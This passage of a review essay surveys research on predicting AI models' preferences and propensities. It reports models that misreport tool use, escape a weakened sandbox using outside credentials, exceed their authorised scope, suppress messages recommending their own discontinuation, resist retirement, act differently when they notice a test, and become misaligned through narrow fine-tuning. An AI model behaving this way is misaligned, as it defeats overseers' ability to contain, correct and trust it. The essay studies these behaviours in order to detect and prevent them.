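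For the most capable models, the forecasts had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that a forecast puts in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the forecasts.

These forecasts concern new cases of a known kind, since the researchers had already seen how each model answered the same questions about other cases. They went further by presenting equivalent decisions in three framings. A model might have to act if the probability exceeds 33%, treat a missed case as twice as costly as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. All three imply the same threshold τ of one third. The researchers then used one formula for every framing:

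logit P(action) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

For example, let α be 0 and β be 2. If z is 0.6, the odds of the event are 1.5 to 1, which is three times the odds at the threshold. Squaring three gives odds of 9 to 1 that the model acts, or a probability of 90%. If z is 0.2, the probability that the model acts is 20%.

The formula takes its threshold from the prompt, so it can predict decisions in a framing it wasn't fitted on. The researchers fitted it on two framings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the forecasts remained highly accurate throughout and explained roughly 60–80% of the variation in decisions. Forecasts for less capable models became significantly less accurate. These models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, so a formula fitted on the other framings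 predicted their decisions poorly.

This is the best evidence so far of prediction in a new kind of situation, but the observer still needs several of the model's answers about each new case to infer z. Only the rule that turns beliefs into decisions carries over from the old domains. Most of the prompts also specified how bad each outcome would be or which threshold to use, so a capable model was predictable partly because it followed instructions. The experiments don't show whether researchers can infer how bad a model would judge outcomes in a new domain to be without being told, which is the harder part of predicting its preferences.

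A model's stated probability was a good measure of its belief. For the best models, this one answer recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from using all the other answers. Self-reports failed in *Strangers to Themselves*, but on a different kind of question. A model asked about a patient has the relevant facts in front of it, whereas one asked how often it gives in to users has to describe its behaviour in conversations it can't see.

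Even good information about a model may not be enough to predict what it will do in a single run. In one experiment, researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for the probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning. Forecasts were usually more accurate when they used other answers the model gave after the same reasoning.

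### Predicting the effects of training

The methods so far predict a model's current behaviour, but a developer also needs to know how the model will behave after further training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) examines whether researchers can predict how training a model towards one value will change its adherence to others. The paper's 66 values come from Anthropic's constitution and include being considerate towards third parties and not asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

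To measure the effects, the researchers trained separate copies of four open-weight models towards individual values. They used two methods: direct preference optimisation on 4,000 pairs of replies and supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 example conversations. The main comparison covers 49 training values. They tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions.

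Let a be the original model's average adherence to a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ its adherence after training. The effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if adherence rises or stays the same

G = (a′ − a)/a if adherence falls

If adherence rises from 0.6 to 0.7, training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, and G is 0.25. If it falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its adherence, and G is −0.25. Training also had large side effects on values other than the target. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with preference optimisation, the average effect on the target value was 0.33, and the average size of the effect on other values, regardless of direction, was 0.18.

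To predict these effects before training, Liu and colleagues turned each value into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were for every pair of values. If two values have similar lists, training towards one should also raise adherence to the other. The simplest method fed a written description of the value to a text encoder. Another encoded example replies that supported or opposed the value. Others used the network's internals, for example by subtracting its average activations on opposing replies from those on supporting ones.

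Similarity between the written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with the measured effects, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. Encoding example replies also did much better than encoding descriptions, so part of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour instead of definitions. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A developer could use these predictions to decide which combinations of values to test first, but could not safely skip the tests.

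The researchers compare this figure with a ceiling of 0.89, which is the best correlation that a symmetric measure of similarity could reach, rather than a noise ceiling. Such a measure gives the same number for how training towards honesty affects tact and how training towards tact affects honesty, although the two effects may differ.

The researchers also tested whether the representations could predict how reliably a model would return to its trained values after violating one. They trained copies of a Qwen model towards 64 different sets of six values, inserted a reply that violated one of the values into a conversation, and checked whether the model's next reply followed its trained values again. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar activation-based representations returned to them more often (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between written descriptions had no significant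 relationship with how often models did so. The researchers deliberately chose sets with a wide range of similarity, which makes a relationship easier to detect, so the correlation might be lower among the sets developers would realistically consider.

As in the study of self-reports, measurements of other models were more informative. The effects of the same training method on different models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, even when the models differed in size and developer. Between the two training methods, the correlations were 0.58 to 0.69. Some of this agreement may come from values that rise after almost any training. But a developer that can afford to train small models towards each value would probably learn more from them about the side effects of training a larger model than from any of these representations, especially if it uses the same training method for both.

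## How do developers use these measurements when deploying a model?

Anthropic measures its models' task preferences before release and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a new model and the developer's tests of it. The results have contributed to at least one product feature, but there seems to be no published case of one delaying or changing a release. Release decisions depend more on propensities, such as how often a model exceeds its permissions or produces prohibited content.

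### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic published its first assessment of this kind in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but tested only Opus 4. The researchers used synthetic tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type (such as factual recall or creative writing) and expected impact (positive, neutral or negative). They also included "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and opt-out tasks, such as "Do nothing".

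Claude saw two tasks at a time and had to complete the one it preferred, so the test measured revealed preferences. The researchers calculated Elo ratings over 75 rounds of comparisons and set the average rating of the opt-out tasks to zero. A negative rating means the model would generally rather do nothing than do the task. At −200, for example, it would choose an average opt-out task about 76% of the time.

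Claude's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, 87.2% of which had negative ratings, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. It also favoured free-choice tasks and had a weak preference for easier ones, but showed no consistent preference between topics or types of task. Its highest-rated tasks included writing a monologue for a time traveller and designing a cheap water filter, and its lowest-rated tasks included creating a lethal virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants.

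Claude preferred about 90% of the tasks without a negative impact to opting out. Because users rarely make harmful requests, Anthropic concluded that most real use matches Claude's preferences. This assumes that the synthetic tasks resemble what users ask for. Training rewards a model for helping people and for refusing harmful requests, so almost any well-trained assistant should prefer ordinary work to doing nothing, and doing nothing to harmful work. The test confirms that training had this effect, but provides little evidence about preferences that nobody intended. Claude's weak preference for easier tasks is more informative about those.

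Anthropic later changed the method. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, it used 3,600 synthetic tasks and calculated how the model's choices correlated with ratings of each task's qualities. According to *Task Preferences*, part of an independent summary of the card, helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of choice in all the models tested. Mythos Preview had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a significant positive correlation with agency, meaning it tended to pick complex tasks it could explore on its own. But hard tasks often leave more room for exploration, so a model that chose tasks only for their difficulty would also appear to prefer agency. Opus 4 had tended to choose easier tasks, but the two results are hard to compare because the method changed.

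Anthropic also began to compare the model's choices with its internal activity. *Section 5*, from the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with its internal representations of emotions, which Anthropic measured with linear probes. The card treats this as a sign that the model's answers had become more reliable. The correlation makes it less likely that the answers are a superficial script, but both measures could still describe the Assistant persona, as the probes in Gemma did.

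Later cards kept the test. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, has separate headings for task preferences and trade-offs. The most recent card accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each Claude card at length, wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card's welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

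### Ending conversations and retiring models

The clearest link between a measured preference and a product is Claude's ability to end conversations. For the 2025 card, Anthropic created 850 simulated users in 18 categories, including abusive users, people seeking legal advice and people asking for dangerous instructions. Another Claude model played these users, and Opus 4 could end the conversation at any point. The researchers counted how often it did so before the seventh turn, the average point at which it ended conversations with a copy of itself. It most often ended conversations involving harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often ended those about coding, legal advice or explanations of concepts.

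The researchers also screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of Opus 4. In 0.55% of them, the model showed apparent distress, most often after repeated requests for harmful, unethical or graphic content.

In August 2025, Anthropic let Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) cites the task preferences, the apparent distress and the simulated conversations as the findings that led to the feature. The company developed it mainly as a precaution with little downside in case models have welfare, which it considers highly uncertain.

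The feature is much narrower than the option in the test. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort after several attempts to redirect it, or when the user asks. Anthropic tells it not to end one when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic acted on the preference only where doing so would barely inconvenience users, which is a sensible way to use such uncertain evidence.

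In November 2025, Anthropic committed to interviewing its models before retiring them and recording their preferences about the development of future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published guidance for those users.

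Some critics want developers to go further. Writing on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many models, especially older versions of Claude, are strongly averse to retirement. The group's data show much less aversion in newer models. Starlight suspects that these models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. But training could also have changed the preference itself, or only how the models talk about it, and interviews can't easily distinguish these possibilities.

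### Learning to answer well

Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the welfare assessments as a whole. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that the model rated its own circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier model, including Mythos Preview, which gave a 4. But Opus 4.7's internal representations of emotion were no more positive than Mythos Preview's. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model answers welfare questions as if someone had trained it to. He quotes and endorses a comparison by Janus, a co-founder of Anima Labs, with a pupil who learns to smile because the school grades itself on its pupils' mental health.

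He says nobody knows what happened, and he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately training for high scores. Developers could produce the same effect by accident if they changed the training until the assessments looked better. Anthropic found that the higher rating came partly from Opus 4.7 giving less weight to its own welfare and more to users and safety. The company said it didn't know whether the model was really less concerned about its welfare or tended to deny such concern when asked.

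Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, shows a wider gap between interviews and ordinary use. Mowshowitz notes that it had the most positive attitude of any model in interviews. But it expressed positive emotion in 17% of the conversations measured in the Claude app, compared with 26% for Opus 5 and 24% for Mythos 5.1. The two measures cover different situations, and a more neutral tone with users might just reflect style. Even so, the interview score was a poor predictor of how positive the model sounded to users.

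The same card also reports that some preferences changed during training. At the start, 40% of Opus 5.5's responses gave weak support to having persistent memory for its own sake, but almost none did by the end. The model always supported memory that users control. Its interest in having a say in its own training also weakened, a change Anthropic says it did not intend and cannot explain. Mowshowitz connects these results with the model's strong deference to people. A deferential model may give whatever answer the questioner seems to want, which would make its stated preferences less valid but no less consistent.

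Self-reports can also change a lot when the model receives more information. In his review *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5 put the probability that its interests matter morally at 41%, then gave estimates of 15–35% after reading the draft system card and other internal documents. New information can be a good reason to change an estimate, but the developer controls which documents the model sees and so could influence the result.

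Anthropic acknowledges many of these problems. It wrote in the 2025 card that it was "not confident" that its analyses of self-reports and revealed preferences gave meaningful insight into Claude's welfare. In the card for Opus 5.5, it says that many of its conclusions rest on self-reports that recent Claude models themselves do not fully trust, and that it can't yet separate welfare from the model's character, tone and awareness of being tested.

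Evaluation awareness has since increased. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) examines the figures for Mythos 5.2. Readings from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the choices. If it made Mythos 5.2 behave better, the audits would understate how often the model misbehaves with real users.

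### What release decisions have depended on

Anthropic has come closest to linking a model's preferences with its release in the 2025 card. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, asked Opus 4 whether it consented to deployment. The model often responded with requests for more information about safeguards. When the question mentioned AI welfare, its responses listed welfare testing, continuous monitoring and independent representation as conditions. Anthropic concluded that its plans "arguably fulfilled" the model's criteria. But those criteria depended on how Eleos framed the question, and Anthropic did not say that an objection would have stopped the release.

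The main reasons for releasing later models were different. The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 (2026) discusses dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and the model's responses to harmful requests and conduct as an agent. The company also bases its broader case about misalignment on its *Risk Report* (August 2026), whose main claims are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

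In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still released the models.

The company then measured how often models break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model's actions. It placed them in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The scenarios were artificial, and Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion of being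 tested than other recent Claude models, so the improvement may be smaller in real use.

OpenAI has gone further and held back a model because of a propensity. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In *AI #197*, published that December, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so the decision only delayed OpenAI's next flagship.

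A preference, such as reliably choosing to finish a task over respecting a limit, might help explain why a model exceeds its authority. A developer can decide whether to delay a release without that explanation, but it needs to know how often the model will exceed its authority and how much damage that could do.

### Simulating a deployment

Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to how often a behaviour will occur in use, because they concentrate on difficult cases and models can often recognise them as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, try to solve both problems by using real conversations. Their method has five steps:

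1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use another model to label each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

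The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. The study therefore tests whether the method could inform a release decision, but does not show that it has informed one.

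In 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble for earlier models, was right seven times. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the method's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation can hide a constant bias, so the researchers also measured how far off each forecast was as a multiple:

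error factor = max(forecast / actual rate, actual rate / forecast)

A forecast that is twice or half the actual rate has an error factor of 2. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the method with the usual test and with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model.

| Alternative forecast | Simulation was closer when the rate changed by 1.5× or more | Simulation was closer when the rate changed by less |
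|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the previous model | 8 of 11 categories | 3 of 9 |
| Usual test with difficult prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than assuming no change. That assumption was already fairly accurate because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's. But a developer deciding whether to release a model most needs to know which behaviours will become more common, and can't learn that by assuming no change.

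The simulation's largest error shows the danger of relying on one forecast. It concerned "calculator hacking", a behavior first seen in GPT-5.1, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulated environment. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the main problem was a mismatch between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's,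 which they have since fixed.

The simulation largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. For ordinary safety and capability tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

The method still has important blind spots:

- **Rare events.** A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.
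- **New uses.** Old conversations can't show what people will ask when a new model gains new tools or abilities.
- **Long interactions.** The method regenerates one reply, so it can miss behaviour that develops as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, however, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.
- **Missing conversations.** The main study excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models.
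- **Hidden intentions.** Deception is often visible only in the model's written reasoning, and future models may reason less openly.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. When the imitator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

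Outside researchers can't usually get recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones.

The method estimates a model's propensity to misbehave, not its preferences. The model never chooses between options, and the forecast would be the same whether the model misbehaved out of habit, confusion or a stable preference for some outcome. This is an advantage for a release decision, because the forecast doesn't depend on explaining the model's behavior.

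### Values in real conversations

Anthropic has also studied how its models behave after release. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes Anthropic's analysis of 309,815 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May 2026, split evenly across three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The researchers included only conversations in which Claude had to weigh trade-offs or make subjective judgements.

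Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the values each reply expressed. The researchers sorted these labels into 339 values, looked for values that tended to appear together, and identified four main axes: deference and caution, warmth and rigour, depth and brevity, and candour and execution. They then compared models and languages, controlling for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to affirm users' ideas and offer comfort, while Opus 4.7 more often questioned assumptions and warned of risks unprompted. Across languages, Claude was warmest in Hindi and more rigorous in English and Russian. A developer that tested only in English would miss that two people with the same business plan might get noticeably different feedback depending on their language.

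These average differences are of limited use for predicting a particular reply, because the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. A Claude model assigned the labels, and it may have judged some languages differently from others. Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some remaining bias. It also says the study describes patterns in replies and does not attribute values to Claude as an agent. A warm reply in Hindi may reflect the conventions of the language, and the study doesn't show that the model would choose warmth over rigour if it had to give one up.

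### From a model to a particular deployment

A deployed system includes the model, its instructions and tools, its users, and perhaps people who check the work. A preprint from May 2026 argues that tests of a model alone therefore can't establish that a particular deployment is aligned. A model's answers to fixed questions support claims about the model, but claims about a conversation or a whole deployment require evidence collected at that level.

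The preprint supports this with a review of 16 alignment benchmarks, none of which tested whether a system helped users verify its answers. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, the researchers gave three leading models the same additional structure to encourage such help. One model's score rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. A company could therefore lose the benefit of a safeguard by switching models, even if its own software stayed the same.

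This is a strong argument against treating one preference score as proof that a model suits a job. It fits the earlier finding that changing the task around a question alters models' choices. Testing the model is still useful, because if it prefers harmful tasks under every set of instructions, a company has good reason to reject it before building anything around it. A reassuring result is less informative, because the deployment may include situations the test left out.

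### What a deployer can do with a preference result

The following uses are proposals. They apply best when a model's work requires choosing between options, because the evidence that preferences affect choices is much stronger than the evidence that they affect effort.

A company could use the results to decide which choices to leave to the model. Suppose an agent handles a queue of customer complaints and tends to pick interesting cases over tedious ones. The company could assign cases in order of arrival, which removes the problem without changing the model. The company has less reason to worry that the agent will handle the tedious cases badly once they are assigned. Taking the choice away is harder when the model gives advice. If it consistently favours certain charities or investments, the company could require it to apply the customer's stated criteria, or not use it for such recommendations.

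The company should test these choices with its own instructions, tools and languages. If the deployed agent will be able to decline or ask for help, the tests should include those options. If the company uses Claude, it also needs a plan for refusals and, in the consumer apps, for conversations that Claude ends.

To check whether the test predicted the agent's behavior after deployment, the company could monitor which cases the agent takes first, passes to a person or abandons, and compare these rates with the test results. Moderate changes are hard to detect in small samples. If the agent chose tedious cases 30% of the time in the test, the company would need about 350 choices each from the test and from deployment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%.

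The test needs repeating when the developer updates the model or the company changes its instructions, tools or users. Behaviour can also drift without a new model, so a preference result from launch day could be out of date within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this.

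## Can preference measurements reveal a misaligned model?

A developer can count how often a model breaks rules without knowing what it prefers, but the count only covers misbehaviour that has already appeared in tests or in use. Measuring preferences might give earlier warning. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that strategically pursues a goal picks its actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome.
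2. It can only do this if it prefers that outcome and the preference influences its behaviour.
3. Researchers can detect the preference by offering the model choices or by examining its activations.
4. They can do so before the model has the ability or opportunity to cause serious harm.

Slama and colleagues treated preference-driven behaviour as a possible precondition for sandbagging. Similarly, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes strategic behaviour as a key prerequisite for people losing control of AI systems.

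### Does harm require a preference?

A model that acts strategically must, almost by definition, prefer some outcome and act on that preference. But a model can also cause harm by mistake, through a bad habit, or in pursuit of a goal that someone else gave it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies assigned goals ranging from sparing a user a ten-minute wait to saving a hundred lives. One harmful action in the study is sending a routine message under another employee's name. A model might do this only because its instructions contained the goal, and then look harmless in a preference test that left the goal out.

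Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how far models' misbehaviour is strategic. They built 11 simulated environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of the environments independently and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. Six of the features should matter to a strategic agent, including a threat to replace it, human review of its actions, and whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text.

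The researchers then measured how much each set of features improved a statistical model's fit to the responses. If A is the improvement from the strategic features alone, B the improvement from the other features alone, and C the improvement from all 12, then

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

The share is the average of A/C, which credits the strategic features with everything that both sets explain, and (C − B)/C, which credits them with none of it. If A, B and C are 60, 50 and 100, the share is 55%.

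The strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation on average, and for 30–70% in most models. The share did not clearly rise or fall with capability. When giving the model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, had a significant effect, the effect was as expected in 92% of cases. Whether the misbehaviour could succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that prominent details of the story influenced the models more than consequences did, although the cues about success were subtle and the models may have missed them. Measuring preferences between outcomes would therefore miss much of what drives misbehaviour in tests like these.

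Researchers may also fail to detect the preference, because it may appear only in certain contexts and a capable model might conceal it. Further training can change a model's preferences, so an early measurement may not describe the model that the developer releases. Finding no effect of preferences on behaviour, as in Slama and colleagues' agentic tests, is only partly reassuring, because the model could still act on a preference that the tests left out.

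### Four possible signs

A model might rank its own survival above human lives, or favour outcomes in which AI systems seize power. Developers should investigate such a result, but it may come from how the question was asked. A model's rankings of human lives can change with the task in which the question appears, and forced choices can make an indifferent model appear to have a preference.

A strange ranking, such as an unexplained fondness for owls, can also be harmless but still give a developer reason to ask where the training data came from. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model that loved owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to love owls too. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only if both models started from the same base model.

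A model that says one thing and chooses another may be concealing its aims, or it may only be doing what the user asked. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* reports a test with 13 travel-booking scenarios in which some options harmed animals. Under neutral instructions, nine of ten models avoided the harmful options less often than the 65% expected from random selection. But the testers had written the harmful option to best match the user's request, so choosing it doesn't show indifference to animals.

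A model's stated values may also be less informative than its choices. *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that short ethical questions are open to reward seeking, where a model gives the answer it has learned in training to expect a reward for. A model could endorse honesty for this reason and still avoid questions whose honest answers are unwelcome, without planning to deceive anyone.

Behaving worse when nobody seems to be watching is more suspicious, because a model with hidden aims has a reason to wait until then. But this behavior can have other causes. A model told that no person will review its work may have to make decisions it would otherwise have referred to someone. A prompt that stresses secrecy can also resemble fiction, and the model may play along. In the UK institute's tests, telling models that people would review their actions had a weak and inconsistent effect.

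A model's activations may also conflict with its answers. For example, a probe might indicate that the model favours a harmful task that it declines. The innocent explanation is that the probe is detecting something other than the model's own preference, such as what the user wants or what a character in the text would like. Gilg and colleagues showed that the same probe can give opposite readings when the model changes persona. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers can't reliably identify a desire by finding an internal state that seems to play the right role, and proposes starting from the system's behaviour in its surroundings. By that standard, a mismatch is a reason to run more behavioural tests but doesn't prove that the model is lying.

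### A case with a known answer

To test such signs, researchers need models they already know are misaligned. They can create some through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated tasks.

In the November 2026 preprint *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues apply a stricter definition of emergent misalignment. A change counts only if it comes from the extra training, appears in both prompts and content outside the training subject, and does not merely reflect a loss of ability. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with benign replies, and these controls barely changed.

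For each behaviour, they expressed the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate.

Most earlier studies summarise a model by the percentage of misaligned replies to a few open-ended questions. Across the 104 trained models, the rate on the usual eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average Δ, so it was a good guide to the overall amount of change, but not to which behaviours had changed. When two models had identical rates, the behaviour on which they differed most differed by a median of 0.28, about four times what sampling error would produce. Averaged over the eight models, training on one dataset of flawed maths gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but raised deception by 0.31. Any single misalignment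 score, whether based on questions or preferences, could miss a specific problem in the same way.

Developers could use these models to test a preference-based screen. The screen's detection rate is the percentage of misaligned models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the percentage of benign controls it flags. Developers would first have to check that the harmful training had worked. Qwen3.8-27B's average rate of misbehaviour barely changed (from 13.5% to 13.7%), possibly because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

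Even a good score on the tested models might not carry over to the models that worry developers most, because nobody trained the tested models to hide their misbehaviour, and it is often blatant. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved in a certain context. Probes may not transfer either. Gilg and colleagues trained one on the ordinary Assistant, and it failed on a model they had trained to be a sadist.

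### Comparing the probability of two replies

Researchers can avoid the expense of generating and grading thousands of replies by writing one aligned and one misaligned reply to a prompt in advance, then calculating the probability the model assigns to each. In the October preprint *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used this method on three copies of a small Qwen model. They had trained one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

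A language model assigns a probability to each token of a reply, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. Longer replies are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so the researchers averaged the logarithms:

q(y | x) = (1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where y is the reply and n is its number of tokens. The model's relative preference for misalignment is

S = q(misaligned reply) − q(aligned reply)

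The change due to training is ΔS, the trained model's S minus the original model's.

Suppose the original model has an average log probability of −2.0 for the misaligned reply and −1.5 for the aligned one, so S is −0.5. If training raises the misaligned reply's figure to −1.6 and leaves the other unchanged, S becomes −0.1 and ΔS is 0.4. The model has moved a long way towards the misaligned reply but still gives the aligned one a higher average log probability. It might produce neither reply when writing freely. Haseeb and Tahir therefore warn that the measure does not directly estimate how often a model generates misaligned text.

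They also had each model write eight replies to each of 168 other prompts, and used a language model to judge them.

| Training data | Average ΔS, 50 prompts | Average ΔS, 10 other prompts | Misaligned free replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.448 | 0.290 | 26.8% |
| Financial advice | 0.470 | 0.296 | 34.5% |
| Extreme sports | 0.412 | 0.290 | 27.3% |

Both methods detected the effect of training in all three models, and ΔS was positive for nearly every prompt. The methods agreed less on how misaligned each model was. The financial model scored highest on every measure, but on the set of ten prompts the three models had almost identical values of ΔS, while their rates of misaligned text differed by up to eight percentage points. Three models are too few for a useful correlation, and the medical model had written all the replies used to calculate ΔS, which may have favoured it.

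The researchers then looked for the cause inside the network. They identified a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and replaced their output with that of the original model. Replacing five heads in each model cut the rate of misaligned free replies by 16 percentage points for medical advice, 38 for financial advice and 31 for sports. Replacing the three heads common to all the models reduced S by 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10 respectively, so the reductions rank the models in the same order on both measures. This agreement is encouraging but weak, because the two tests replaced different sets of heads and three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

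The likelihood method has the same weakness as a forced choice, because the researcher supplies both options. The method could help track small changes during training, but developers still need to let a model write its own responses to estimate how often it will misbehave.

### What a flag would mean

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms if misaligned models are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 models is misaligned, and that a screen flags 80% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. These rates are invented. Out of 10,000 models:

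| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Aligned | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged models are misaligned, so a flag raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to about 14%. That is enough to justify investigating a model, but not enough to conclude that it is misaligned.

Even if the screen caught every misaligned model, the share of flagged models that are misaligned would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 45%, with the screen still catching 80% of misaligned models. Developers should therefore spend as much effort testing a screen on ordinary models as on misaligned ones.

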